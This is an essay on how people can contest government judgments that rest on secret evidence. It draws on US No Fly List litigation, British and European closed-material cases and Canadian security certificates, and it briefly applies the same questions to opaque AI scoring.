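# Contesting AI judgments when the person judged cannot see the evidence

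## What does it take to contest a judgment based on evidence you cannot see?

Governments have long acted against people on evidence those people may not see. They keep travellers off aircraft, put names on terrorist watchlists, deport foreigners and freeze assets under sanctions, often based on a file that is partly or wholly classified. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union have had to decide whether the state must tell the person anything, how much it must tell them, and who checks the evidence that stays hidden. The same problem arises when someone acts on a score, flag, match, summary or recommendation that an AI system has produced about a person, and that person cannot examine the data or the model behind it.

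In March 2024 Mustafa Zeidan, a US citizen living in southern California, tried to fly from Los Angeles to Amman. He had been travelling to Jordan to look after his mother, who has diabetes and poor sight. The airline's staff could not print his boarding pass and told him he could not board. An officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, confirmed this and suggested that he write to DHS TRIP, the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, through which travellers can ask the government to review a watchlist listing. He wrote the next day, and in mid-May TSA replied that he was on the No Fly List as a person who "may be a threat to ..." People on the list may not board aircraft to, from, within or over the United States.

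Those words come from the statute that gives TSA its power, so Zeidan could learn from the letter which law the agency had used, but nothing about himself. These facts are his allegations, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia recounts them in *Abu Irshaid v. Garland*, and he did not say in his complaint that he had taken the next step of asking for fuller reasons. But with only that letter to go on, he could have written back little more than that he was not a threat.

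### The parts of an answer

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) wrote for the US Supreme Court that the essence of due process is that a person facing serious loss should have "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it." This is missing when the person judged cannot see the evidence. Providing it takes several things in practice, and each can fail separately.

Notice means telling a person that an authority has made, or is considering, a decision about them. Without it, someone may blame years of airport trouble on bad luck. Most people on the terrorist watchlist, the larger US database of known and suspected terrorists from which the No Fly List is drawn, are in roughly this position. They may face extra searches, but so do many travellers who are on no list (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2023), so they cannot infer from a search that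 they are listed.

When the evidence is secret, an authority may offer the person a summary of its reasons, or gist, with the secret parts taken out. The more specific the summary, the more it helps, as the cases of two travellers discussed in *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (Judge Pillard, 2026) illustrate. The government told one of them, Tarhuni, that it was concerned about the nature and purpose of his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He sent a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government took him off the list, citing his submissions among other information. The other, Saad bin Khalid, received a summary that referred to an "association with a known terrorist organization" and to his candour in an FBI interview in 2012, when he was a minor. He could offer little except denials, replying that he had no such association and had told the truth as he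 remembered it. He stayed on the list, and Judge Pillard rejected his appeal in April 2026. The secret files may have differed as much as the summaries did, so the comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused the different outcomes.

A hearing lets people put their side, in person or in writing, to whoever decides. Without one, a person may know exactly which fact is wrong and have no way to correct it. It also matters that the decision-maker is independent, with no stake in the original accusation, because otherwise the objection goes back to the people who raised the suspicion. The American arrangement is mixed because the Threat Screening Center, which keeps the watchlist, reads the traveller's reply and makes a recommendation, but the head of TSA decides. In Khalid's case, the TSA findings closely tracked the Center's recommendation, and Pillard thought it reasonable for one agency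 to credit the other. An appeal takes the decision to a different body, which for Khalid was a federal court.

The last requirement is a remedy, the power to change the decision and repair the harm it did. Ahmad Chebli got a remedy without an explanation. He sued over his placement on the No Fly List in April 2021, and within a month the government told him that he no longer met the criteria. According to his lawyers, in ACLU-DC's *Chebli v. Kable* (2021), it never explained why he had been on the list or what had changed. The FBI also took Yonas Fikre off the list and promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information." A trial judge then dismissed his lawsuit as moot, but the Supreme Court let it go forward, as Howe (2024) reported in *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*. Fikre did not know what the information was, so it is hard to see how much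 comfort the promise could give him.

### The American balancing test

How much of this a person gets in the United States depends largely on a case about disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency wrote to a man named Eldridge that his disability seemed to have ended, and gave its reasons. He disputed them in writing and lost. He then sued, arguing that the government owed him a full hearing before it stopped the payments, where the rules offered one only afterwards. The Supreme Court disagreed, and told judges to consider three things in such disputes:

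- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of any added safeguard
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the safeguard

If the test is treated as arithmetic, it requires a safeguard when the harm prevented would exceed the burden of providing the safeguard. That harm is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of a wrongful loss. No court does this calculation with real numbers, and Powell himself warned that more was involved than "ad hoc weighing of fiscal and administrative burdens."

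The majority weighed each factor against Eldridge. He would get back pay if he won later, so only his income in the meantime was at stake. But the wait exceeded a year, and Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had lost its house and was sleeping in one bed. The majority thought the risk of error was modest because disability decisions depend mostly on doctors' reports, where the honesty of witnesses seldom matters. Extra hearings would also cost the government money.

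Powell considered a prior hearing unnecessary partly because the agency gave the claimant's representative full access to everything it had relied on. In the leading American authority for giving people less than a hearing, the Court therefore assumed that they could read the file. A classified file removes that safeguard. The evidence may also include informants' statements and second-hand reports, and the Court thought written procedures were a poor way to judge the credibility of such material. Under the test, the second factor should weigh more heavily in these cases.

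Some judges have agreed. *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*, a 2016 legal report by the Congressional Research Service, describes how a federal court in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) applied the test to the earlier version of DHS TRIP, which would not even confirm that someone was listed. The court found that listing seriously restricted people's liberty. It also found a high risk of error, because officials needed only reasonable suspicion to list someone and then reviewed a record that only they had written. It accepted the importance of national security but thought the government could protect it by giving people summaries of the evidence or by showing the evidence to lawyers with security clearance. The government then rewrote the procedure, and Khalid's letter came from the new version.

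Under the new procedure, the balance has instead favored the government. In *Busic v. Transportation Security Administration* (2023), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that the three factors "cut decisively" for the government. Julienne Busic openly admitted that she had helped hijack an airliner in 1976, but she disputed what a crime nearly fifty years old could prove about her now. Pillard then relied on *Busic* to hold that the same process was adequate for Khalid, who denied the accusations against him. That reasoning is open to question, because a procedure that carries little risk of error for someone who admits the facts may carry a high risk for someone who disputes them, and Pillard's opinion contains no estimate of how often the process misjudges people.

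Because the test weighs every consideration against the others, it guarantees no minimum. A strong enough security interest could in principle reduce the reasons a person receives to almost nothing. Where European human rights law recognises a minimum, the person must learn enough of the allegations to give a real answer, and a state that will not disclose that much must stop relying on the material, however good its grounds for secrecy. Judges still balance interests when deciding whether to require more disclosure than that. The contrast is not absolute, since the US Supreme Court has held that a citizen detained as an enemy combatant must receive "fair notice of the factual basis for his classification."

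### Why governments hold the evidence back

These reasons are real. If only three people were in the room when a suspect said something, and one of them was an informer, telling the suspect what the state knows reveals who talked. If the state discloses an intercepted call, it loses the intercept, because the suspect changes his phone and so does everyone he warns. An exposed informer may be killed, which is irreversible, whereas the government can later take a traveller off a list. The informer is also not in court to argue against disclosure.

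Much intelligence also belongs to foreign services, which share it on the understanding that the recipient will not pass it on without permission. A government that breaks this promise to defend a lawsuit may not receive the next warning, and no judge will ever see that loss. Agencies within one country have a similar worry. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch has argued that agencies share watchlist data freely because they need not fear its release whenever someone barred from flying sues.

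Disclosure can also alert suspects. A hearing before someone is listed would warn that person in time to act. Even confirming or denying that someone is listed would help an adversary, since a group could have each member apply for redress and learn which of them the state had noticed. Officials cannot safely reassure only the people who are not listed, because anyone who received no answer could infer that they were. The policy is therefore to neither confirm nor deny that a person is listed.

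The mosaic theory takes the argument furthest. It holds that items of little use alone can "take on added significance where combined with other items of information," as the legal scholar David Pozen put it in a passage quoted by Just Security. A date in one summary and a city in another might together identify a source. Jaffer (2010) wrote in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument, which is harder to check. A judge can read an informer's report and consider whether releasing it would expose the informer, but cannot easily rule out that a harmless-looking fragment would reveal something when combined with other information.

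Some secrecy rules cover a whole class of information, with no judgment about each item. TSA rules bar disclosure of information used in passenger screening, and in *Busic* that bar settled the request for the full record without any inquiry into what her file would reveal. Even a strong reason for hiding evidence has no bearing on whether the evidence is true.

### Hidden evidence, hidden models, unreadable models

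Suppose a border agency uses a machine-learning model to score travellers, and one of them scores badly. The score might rest on a classified report, which is the watchlist problem that the secret-evidence cases deal with. Or the traveller might be allowed to see every fact about himself but not the model, because the company that built it claims a trade secret or because the agency fears that people who know what raises a score will game it. Or the agency might publish the whole model, and still neither the traveller nor anyone at the agency could say why those facts produced that score.

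AI can add the last two obstacles to the first, and each needs a different remedy. A lawyer with security clearance can read a secret report. A court can order a company to show its model to an expert who promises confidentiality. Neither measure helps much if nobody can interpret the model, because even a judge with access to everything would find it nearly as hard as the traveller to tell why the model reached its judgment.

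Older automated screening avoided that last difficulty. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSA analysts used intelligence to write rules describing higher-risk passengers, and a customs system flagged the passengers who matched them. Someone in government could therefore explain why a traveller had matched, even if nobody would tell the traveller.

### Contesting, understanding and recourse

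Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it changed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it more narrowly, as having enough information to demand that the decision be revoked. The broader definition suits secret-evidence cases better, because a person can have good information and nobody to take it to.

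Their example of an explanation is a bank's statement that it would have approved a loan had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher. This helps the applicant understand something about the decision. If she finds better-paid work and applies again, she is using algorithmic recourse, which means taking steps towards a better result next time on the assumption that the present decision was correct. If she sees that the bank recorded her income wrongly and demands a new decision, she is contesting. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) draws the same distinction between recourse, which takes the decision as valid, and contesting, which starts from the possibility that it is not.

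Recourse, or advice on what to change to get a different outcome, is of little use to someone on a watchlist. Khalid cannot redo an interview from 2012. Chebli says that the FBI listed him after he refused to become an informer. If that is right, recourse would have meant advising him to become one.

Freiesleben and colleagues also distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It can be wrong about the person, as when a bank turns away someone who would have repaid. It can also be wrong about the evidence, when the recorded facts, properly read, do not make the conclusion probable enough to meet the decision-maker's threshold. Reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, so the evidence on file can justify a listing that is mistaken about the person. Secrecy divides the knowledge needed to find either error between the traveller and the judge. The traveller knows his own life but cannot see how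 it was interpreted in the file, while a judge reading in private sees the file but has only general denials to test it against. Khalid guessed that his listing rested on statements by his estranged mother, whom he called unreliable. The judges read the secret record and upheld the listing, and their published opinion leaves open whether he had guessed right.

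## Must people be told that they have been listed or judged?

The government had told Khalid that he was on the No Fly List, so he could at least guess at the evidence. Before 2015 it would not have told him that, and it still does not tell people whether they are on the larger watchlist. People who don't know that officials have judged them cannot use any of the other protections, so courts have had to decide when the government may keep the judgment itself secret.

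### How a name gets onto the lists

A listing starts when a federal agency nominates someone. The Threat Screening Center then decides whether the agency's information supports a reasonable suspicion that the person has engaged in terrorism, is doing so now or intends to, as Judge Rushing (2025) explained in *Long v. Bondi*. Preparing or helping with an attack also counts. The person has no part in this process. The Center receives about 113,000 nominations a year, according to a court opinion quoted in *4th Circuit panel rejects rights to travel and to due process*, a Papers, Please! blog post that is highly critical of the lists.

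Reasonable suspicion is the standard that lets a police officer stop someone briefly in the street. It requires more than a hunch but much less than "more likely than not". Unlike a street stop, a listing has no end date, although the Center reviews the records of US citizens and permanent residents twice a year.

For the No Fly List, the Center must also find that the person poses one of two threats. The first is terrorism against an aircraft, the United States itself, or its facilities or interests abroad. The second is a violent act of terrorism anywhere, which the person must be "operationally capable" of committing. By 2025 Rushing could set out these criteria in a published opinion. When Judge Brown decided *Latif v. Holder* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon in 2014, she could read the criteria then in force only in private, and she could not describe them in her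 ruling.

### The travellers who got no answer

Thirteen people brought that case, four of them veterans of the US armed forces. All had tried and failed to board flights after January 2009. Steven Washburn, who had served in the Air Force, did board a flight from London to Mexico City, but it turned back three and a half hours after takeoff. Abdullatif Muthanna, whose wife and children lived in Yemen, attempted a thirty-six-day journey there by land and sea, but a ship's captain refused to take him on the recommendation of US border officials. The government did not contest these accounts for the purposes of the ruling.

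Each of the thirteen applied to DHS TRIP. The replies neither confirmed nor denied a listing, and gave no reasons and no assurance about future flights. Some travellers could then appeal to a federal appeals court, where the government would show its file to the judges privately. A traveller could lose there without learning whether they had been listed.

The government argued that nobody has a constitutional right to the most convenient form of travel, and that audits and judicial review kept the risk of mistakes low. Brown rejected both arguments. She wrote that a flying ban "turns routine international travel into an odyssey," and she cited the case of a woman named Ibrahim, whom the government had put on the No Fly List through human error in 2004. The government soon took her off the list, but nobody discovered the original error until 2013, and her difficulties continued in the meantime.

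Brown thought that judicial review did little to catch such errors, because the judges would read the same one-sided file as the Center and ask only whether it supported a reasonable suspicion. The person the file was about was best placed to notice a wrong date or another man's phone number in it, but did not know the file existed.

She also compared the travellers with others whom the government had accused on secret evidence. The Treasury had frozen the assets of KindHearts, a charity, over alleged links to Hamas. The thirteen travellers had received nothing, whereas KindHearts eventually received 35 documents and a three-page summary of the classified evidence. A court still found that the government had not given KindHearts proper notice.

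Brown held the process unconstitutional but required only modest changes. She refused to make the government disclose classified information and left it to design the new procedure. The government had to tell these travellers whether they were on the list and give reasons that would let them reply with relevant evidence. It could withhold even this information where disclosure would create an undue risk to national security, if it decided case by case and a court could review the decision.

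In 2015 the government changed the procedure. A US citizen or permanent resident who has been refused boarding now gets a letter confirming the listing if the Center considers it correct. The traveller can then ask for a second letter, which identifies the criterion for the listing and summarises the unclassified information supporting it, as far as the government thinks is safe. In *Kashem v. Barr*, a later stage of the same litigation, the parties disputed how full that summary must be.

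The reasons in the second letter may not be the reasons the person was first listed. Saadiq Long, an American who had served in the Air Force and was living in Qatar, learned from an airline in 2012 that he was on the list. When DHS TRIP eventually gave him reasons, it cited a November 2015 arrest in Turkey and training he had allegedly taken part in. The arrest came three years after he learned he was listed, so it cannot have been an original reason for listing him.

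### The larger watchlist

The 2015 change did not extend to the larger watchlist. Twenty-three US citizens who believed they were on it sued, and in 2019 they won in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (*Elhady v. Kable*). They argued that the government had restricted their freedom to travel, at home and abroad, and had falsely branded them as terrorists. Judge Anthony Trenga agreed that the Constitution protected their interests in travel and reputation. He found a high risk of error and ruled that the existing redress process did too little to reduce it.

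The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, reversed his ruling in March 2021. Due process applies only when the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property. According to Justia's summary of *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), the court found no such loss in the delays these travellers described, because history and precedent give the government latitude to regulate travel and guard the borders. The claim about reputation failed too, because it required the government to have branded people publicly and the watchlist is secret. That secrecy also kept the travellers from answering the accusation.

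The court found no loss of liberty, so it did not have to decide whether the redress process was good enough. It also doubted that judges could demand more. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2021) reported that the court thought the government's interest extraordinarily strong and the private interests comparatively weak, and that it was reluctant to second-guess Congress on procedure.

The finding that the travellers had lost nothing is the most doubtful part of this reasoning. Papers, Please! quotes the court's remark that "Plaintiffs can travel internationally by boat," which Muthanna had tried to do. *Elhady Reversed*, an essay on the two rulings, argues that courts play down the real harm to plaintiffs by routinely deferring to claims of national security. But the Sixth and Tenth Circuits had upheld such watchlists before the Fourth Circuit did, as Lawfare, a publication on national security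 law, noted at the time.

A listing can also affect someone's work. By 2020 Long was off the No Fly List and driving a truck in Oklahoma. He applied to TSA for a credential to enter secure transport facilities and for another to haul hazardous materials. TSA approved the first, then withdrew its approval, calling it a mistake, and in May 2025 it provisionally refused both.

To sue in federal court, a person must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can repair, which is hard when the alleged cause is secret. The government argued that TSA used the watchlist only as a pointer to the underlying intelligence, so the listing itself had not caused Long to lose his credentials. Rushing replied that without the listing, TSA's search would have found nothing to investigate. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit let Long challenge the listing, but only over the loss of his credentials.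 It rejected his complaint that the government had shared his status with local police, because that was not a public disclosure either.

Long had better evidence than most people would have. The government had once confirmed that he was on the No Fly List, which includes only people on the watchlist, and TSA's regulations provide for watchlist searches when it vets applicants. Someone who is merely searched more often would struggle to show as much, whether an analyst's suspicion or a machine's score led to the searches. Long has so far won only the chance to argue his case. In Khalid's separate suit over the watchlist, the D.C. Circuit (2026) agreed with a trial court that it had no power to give him relief.

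### Removal without an explanation

People who get off the No Fly List may never learn why they were on it. Yonas Fikre alleged that the government had listed him after he refused to inform on members of his religious community, as Dorsey (2024) recounts. According to Justia's summary of *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed him in 2016 and then argued that his lawsuit was moot, meaning that a court had nothing left to decide.

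Eight years later the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Howe explained that a defendant who stops the conduct that led to a lawsuit has a "formidable burden" to show that it will not resume. Otherwise the defendant could stop, wait for the judge to dismiss the case and start again. If Fikre's allegations are true, his religious life helped put him on the list. The government's promise covered only what it already knew, so it would not cover any new information about his religious life. If the government had explained the original listing, a court could have judged how likely he was to be listed again.

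The Hill reported in *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* that the government had warned that letting such cases continue could force it to disclose classified information. The justices did not accept this as a reason to end the case. Justice Gorsuch called the judgment provisional, so the government may still prove that the dispute is over.

How much the decision helps a traveller depends on what they have asked a court to do. Long had received almost the same promise, and the Fourth Circuit revived his No Fly claims because he too was challenging the government's original grounds for listing him. Another traveller, Moharam, had asked only for review of TSA's decision to keep him on the list. When the Center removed him, the D.C. Circuit held that his case was moot. Removal can still end some cases before the traveller learns what the accusation was.

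### What confirmation would give away

A policy of neither confirming nor denying that someone is listed works only if officials follow it consistently, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*. Officials in *Latif* were inconsistent. FBI agents had told at least six of the thirteen travellers that they were on the list, and had suggested to four that they could get off it by talking to the FBI or becoming informants. DHS TRIP then sent all thirteen letters that did not confirm whether they were listed.

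A British tribunal recently examined a similar inconsistency in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order that reportedly required it to keep the ability to supply its users' data in decrypted form. The tribunal had to decide whether confirming that the notice existed would damage national security, as she argued, when newspapers had already quoted government sources on the subject.

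The law favoured the Home Secretary, because British judges normally accept a minister's assessment of a security risk unless it is irrational or legally flawed. But how far they defer depends on their confidence in how officials prepared the assessment, and the evidence here gave them little confidence. Her witness maintained that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" the notice. She said that inquiries into the leaks had found no government source, but gave no details. The tribunal had also made the existence of Apple's lawsuit public in April 2025, over her objection, and she produced no assessment showing that this had done any harm. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), on the Administrative Court Blog, praised the judges for testing her claims against the evidence instead of treating witness statements as conclusive.

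The judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the press briefings. The government had also let Apple brief senior US officials. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges wrote, "Anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows," and observed that Google's chatbot would give the answer to anyone who asked. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the notice existed, because doing so would tell adversaries nothing they could not find elsewhere. According to Keenan and Basri, no court had previously publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

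The ruling is a narrow precedent for watchlists because Apple already had the notice and the dispute was about telling the public. The contents remain secret for now, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful. Few travellers' listings have been reported in newspapers. But judges can still ask, as they did in Apple's case, how much confirming a traveller's listing would tell an adversary beyond what he could already work out.

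The main objection to notifying people is that it would alert real suspects. The objection is strongest before the government has acted, but even then American courts have not always accepted it. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit required the State Department to warn groups before designating them as foreign terrorist organisations, unless it could show a need for secrecy in the particular case.

The objection that notice would alert a suspect is much weaker once airline staff have turned him away, since that alerts him too. The *Latif* plaintiffs asked for notice only after this had happened. Confirmation still adds something, because a passenger might think the airline had confused him with someone else. It helps an innocent traveller much more than a terrorist, because the terrorist already has good reason to suspect the truth, while the innocent traveller cannot otherwise tell whether there is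 anything to contest.

Since 2015, the government has confirmed No Fly listings to citizens and permanent residents in this position, but it has not extended the procedure to foreigners. The reason is probably that citizens and permanent residents have stronger constitutional claims. The fear of alerting suspects does not explain the difference, because a refusal at the airport alerts a foreigner just as effectively.

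The objection is stronger for the larger watchlist, because an extra search does not reveal to people that they are listed, so confirmation would tell them something new. But when TSA refused Long's credentials, its letter told him that he "may pose a security threat" under a rule that covers watchlist searches. Refusing to confirm the listing after that conceals very little from him, and he has good reason to contest the decision because he lost work.

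## How much of the case must be disclosed for an answer to be possible?

A traveller who receives a letter confirming that he is on the No Fly List can do little to contest it until he knows roughly what officials think he did. Courts disagree about how much officials must disclose. European and Canadian judges have set a fixed minimum, at least when someone's liberty is at stake. American judges weigh disclosure against security in each case, and they accepted a one-sentence disclosure for one traveller.

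### One accusation at three levels of detail

Suppose an informer tells an intelligence service that a man called Karim trained at a militant camp. The informer has confused him with someone else. Karim was in the same country that summer, but at a cousin's wedding two hundred miles away.

Officials might tell Karim only that they suspect him of links to a terrorist group, much as they told Khalid of an association with an organisation they did not name. Karim can deny it and send letters from his employer and neighbours, but a guilty man could do that too. He could also explain every trip and acquaintance he can remember, hoping to cover whatever worries them. That is slow, and it may give them new reasons to suspect him.

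If they tell him instead that he was at a camp near a named town between 3 and 17 June, he can look for wedding photographs, a hotel bill and relatives who saw him. If he did pass through the town, he can explain why. He can do this without knowing who accused him. This much detail won't always be enough, though. If the informer got the month wrong, officials can accept his alibi for June and still suspect he was there in July. Someone who spent that fortnight alone may have no alibi.

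If Karim could read the informer's statement, he could challenge the evidence as well as the accusation. He might notice that the man described is ten years older than he is, or that the informer was only repeating what someone else had said. He might recognise the informer as a former business partner who owes him money, but then the informer's identity would no longer be secret from him.

### The fixed minimum

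Judges at the European Court of Human Rights also used a training camp as their example in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the September 2001 attacks, the United Kingdom began detaining, without trial, foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. A detainee could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), which could rely on closed material, evidence that he and his own lawyers could not see. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, read that material and argued for the detainee, but after reading it could not speak to him without SIAC's permission.

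The court recognised that such a lawyer can do little if the detainee has nothing to tell him. It therefore required the state to tell each man enough to give his advocate "effective instructions", which in practice means facts the advocate can use to challenge the accusation. A man accused of attending a camp at a stated place between stated dates could supply an alibi, or another reason for being there, without knowing the source of the accusation. But if he heard only general assertions, and the judges relied solely or decisively on closed material, the hearing was unfair.

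The court applied this test to nine men. Five knew the allegations in detail, including purchases of particular telecommunications equipment and meetings with named suspects on given dates, and the court thought they could have answered them. The government accused two others of raising money for groups linked to al-Qaeda. One had seen evidence that large sums passed through his bank account, and the other had seen evidence that he had raised money by fraud. Neither had seen the evidence connecting the money to terrorism, so each could have fully accounted for the money without addressing that alleged connection. The last two knew little more than that they were accused of belonging to certain extremist groups.

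The court ruled for these four men even though it had no basis to find that the government had kept anything secret without good reason. Judges balancing the two sides could have counted those reasons in the government's favour.

A few months later the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whether the same minimum applied to control orders, which ministers used to impose curfews, electronic tags and visitor limits on terrorism suspects they did not prosecute. In the case, usually called *AF (No 3)*, all nine judges followed the European ruling, according to the UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and Others*. The Law Gazette's *Closed material* reported that a hearing can be fair even though much of the evidence stays closed, provided the person under the order knows enough about the allegations to give effective instructions.

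General assertions were not enough, Lord Phillips wrote, "however cogent the case based on the closed materials may be." He was rejecting the argument the judges found hardest to dismiss, that keeping an overwhelming secret case from a man may do him no injustice because telling him would change nothing. He reasoned that judges who have heard only one side can rarely be sure that no answer exists. Another English judge, Robert Megarry, had observed forty years earlier that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not." Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because he thought the European ruling bound the court. He believed that ruling was wrong and feared it might destroy the system of control orders.

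Canadian judges reached a similar position in two steps. Canadian ministers can issue a security certificate, which declares a non-citizen inadmissible and leads to deportation if a judge finds it reasonable. Under the original law, the person might see almost none of the evidence and had no special advocate. In *Charkaoui v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2007), Chief Justice McLachlin of the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that the person could be left with "no idea as to what needs to be said." This also hurts the judge, because only the person knows which facts are missing from the file. The court required the government to provide either the necessary information or "a substantial substitute" for it.

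Parliament responded by adding special advocates, but it was not clear whether a good enough advocate would allow the government to tell the person nothing. Simon Noël, the trial judge in Mohamed Harkat's case, thought a certificate might rest entirely on one very sensitive source whose identity even a summary would reveal, and he read the new law as allowing the case to continue without one.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Citizenship and Immigration) v. Harkat* (2014), McLachlin held that he was wrong. Everyone named in a certificate must personally receive an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure, enough to guide both their own lawyers and the special advocate. She quoted Lord Phillips but went slightly further, requiring that the person know the essence of the evidence as well as the allegations. If the case against Karim depended on someone's claim to have seen him at the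 camp, for example, he would have to be told of that claim. Harkat still lost, as the court upheld the amended law and restored Noël's finding that the certificate was reasonable.

The EU Court of Justice distinguished allegations from evidence more sharply in *ZZ* (2013). The Home Office had refused on security grounds to let ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, back into Britain, where he had lived for years with his family. The court held that a person in his position must always learn "the essence of the grounds" for the decision. National judges could withhold the evidence, because disclosing it might endanger someone's life or reveal how investigators work. But they had to consider whether evidence the person had been unable to challenge deserved less weight. This is a sensible protection, and it requires no further disclosure.

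### Where the minimum stops

In Britain, the minimum disclosure required depends on the kind of case. The Home Office suspended Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, in 2006 after police arrested his brother and cousin during an investigation into a plot against airliners. He lost his security clearance and sued for race and religious discrimination. The Home Office defended itself partly with closed material, and Tariq argued that *AF (No 3)* entitled him to enough of it to instruct his special advocate.

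In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the minimum disclosure required in control order cases did not apply to Tariq's discrimination claim. The majority reasoned first that his job was at stake rather than his liberty. Its second argument was that the government could abandon a control order to protect a secret, but here it was the defendant. If it could neither disclose the material nor rely on it, it might have to pay compensation for discrimination that had never happened. Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought that a person's right to know the opposing case should not be weaker because the claim was about employment. The majority's second argument seems stronger than its first, because people can suffer as much from losing a career as from some of the restrictions that did trigger the minimum.

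British courts have since had to decide which cases require the fixed minimum of disclosure. It covers detention and applications for bail from it. It also covers TPIMs, the measures that replaced control orders, which use closed material and special advocates under procedures modelled on SIAC's, as Lexploria, a legal research site, explains. In 2015 the Court of Appeal extended the minimum to a bank that the Treasury had cut off from the British financial system. The ruling in Tariq's case excluded employment claims and disputes over security clearance.

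The disclosure requirement does not cover ordinary deportation appeals either, because the European guarantee of a fair trial does not apply to decisions about whether foreigners may enter or stay. Oddly, the Home Secretary must tell a foreigner in London the core of the case against him if she imposes a curfew on him, but may not have to if she deports him. *ZZ* narrowed that gap only for people who could rely on EU free-movement law.

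### Weighing disclosure against security

American courts have raised a similar objection to general assertions. In 2004 the US Treasury froze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon, Al Haramain, and then designated it as a supporter of terrorism. The charity had to guess at most of the reasons. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that leaving the charity to guess did not give it adequate notice. The government could use classified evidence, but it had to take reasonable steps to reduce the unfairness, such as writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with security clearance. The court still let the designation stand because it thought better notice would not have changed the outcome.

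The same court applied *Al Haramain* to the No Fly List when four of the *Latif* travellers, all US citizens, challenged the procedure that the government had introduced in 2015. Judge Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, began from a demanding rule. Travellers are presumptively entitled to all the reasons for their listing, and the government may withhold a reason only if two conditions hold:

- the reason is classified and truly bears on national security
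- the government cannot reduce the unfairness, for example with a summary or a cleared lawyer, without harming national security

A reviewing court should make officials explain what they have withheld, why, and why nothing less drastic would do. In principle, this is close to the European position. They differ when officials have justified the secrecy and shown that nothing less drastic would do, because under this approach the government can then keep the reason secret and keep the person on the list.

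All four men had received letters under the new procedure. In three of the letters, the government made fairly detailed allegations. It alleged that one man had distributed a militant cleric's lectures, emailed the cleric, and written posts on his website in favour of bombing Jewish settlements. It also alleged that another had admitted to weapons training at a camp in Somalia and to fighting alongside militants there, and that the third had told the FBI, which interviewed him twelve times, that he had joined and trained with an armed group in Somalia. Fisher stressed that no court had found any of this to be true and that the men disputed the government's view of them.

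In a single sentence, the government told the fourth man that it was worried about the "nature and purpose" of a trip he had made to Yemen in 2010. It gave the rest of its explanation privately to the judges.

None of the four received any original evidence, such as recordings or transcripts, and the government conceded that the letters did not contain all of its reasons. Fisher ruled for the government anyway. He and his colleagues had read the classified filings and were satisfied that the missing reasons were sensitive and that officials could not safely summarise them. The record did not show that any of the men had a lawyer with the right security clearance. The judges also thought that extra disclosure would not have helped, since the government had not withheld "the sole or predominant reason" for listing them.

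Fisher held that travellers should normally see the unclassified evidence itself, not just a summary. These men had not seen it, but he found any error harmless because he was not persuaded that the evidence would have let them undermine their listings.

This is the argument Lord Phillips had refused to accept. To call an error harmless, a judge has to imagine what the person would have said and then decide that it would not have been good enough. That is easier when the person has already answered a detailed allegation that the undisclosed evidence merely repeats, and much harder when the judge does not know what the answer would have been about. One of the men, for instance, apparently did not deny making damaging statements while detained in Kenya and Ethiopia, but said they were coerced. Fisher replied that the man already knew the facts missing from his letter. He knew how his captors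 had treated him, but he could not know how the agents had written down what he said, and he would need that record to show that the interrogation was unreliable.

The ruling is weakest for the man who had been to Yemen. Three of the letters support the claim that the government had generally disclosed its reasons, but his does not, and Fisher accepted that the man had received no summary of the evidence. The case against him rested heavily on a classified file, as did the cases against the two detainees in the European Court of Human Rights who knew only which groups they were accused of joining. He would probably have won under that court's test, but the test might not apply to him. The court designed it for men facing indefinite detention, and British judges have been reluctant to extend it to lesser harms.

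Even so, a sentence like the one about Yemen can sometimes be enough. Tarhuni had received almost the same words about his travel to Libya, and officials cited his account of it when they took him off the list. The sentence is vaguer than a dated allegation, but a traveller can tell from a country and a year which part of his life to explain. An honest account may satisfy officials who are worried about the whole trip because they can't see why anyone would go. But if they are worried about a single meeting, the traveller could describe three months in Yemen without mentioning it.

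The two outcomes do not show which of these explanations is right. The man who had been to Yemen contested the government's concerns but, like the other three, sent no evidence with his reply. He may have had a good answer but been unable to tell that it was relevant, or he may have had no good answer. The judges had read a file that persuaded them he met the criteria for listing, and nobody outside the case can tell whether he could have explained its contents.

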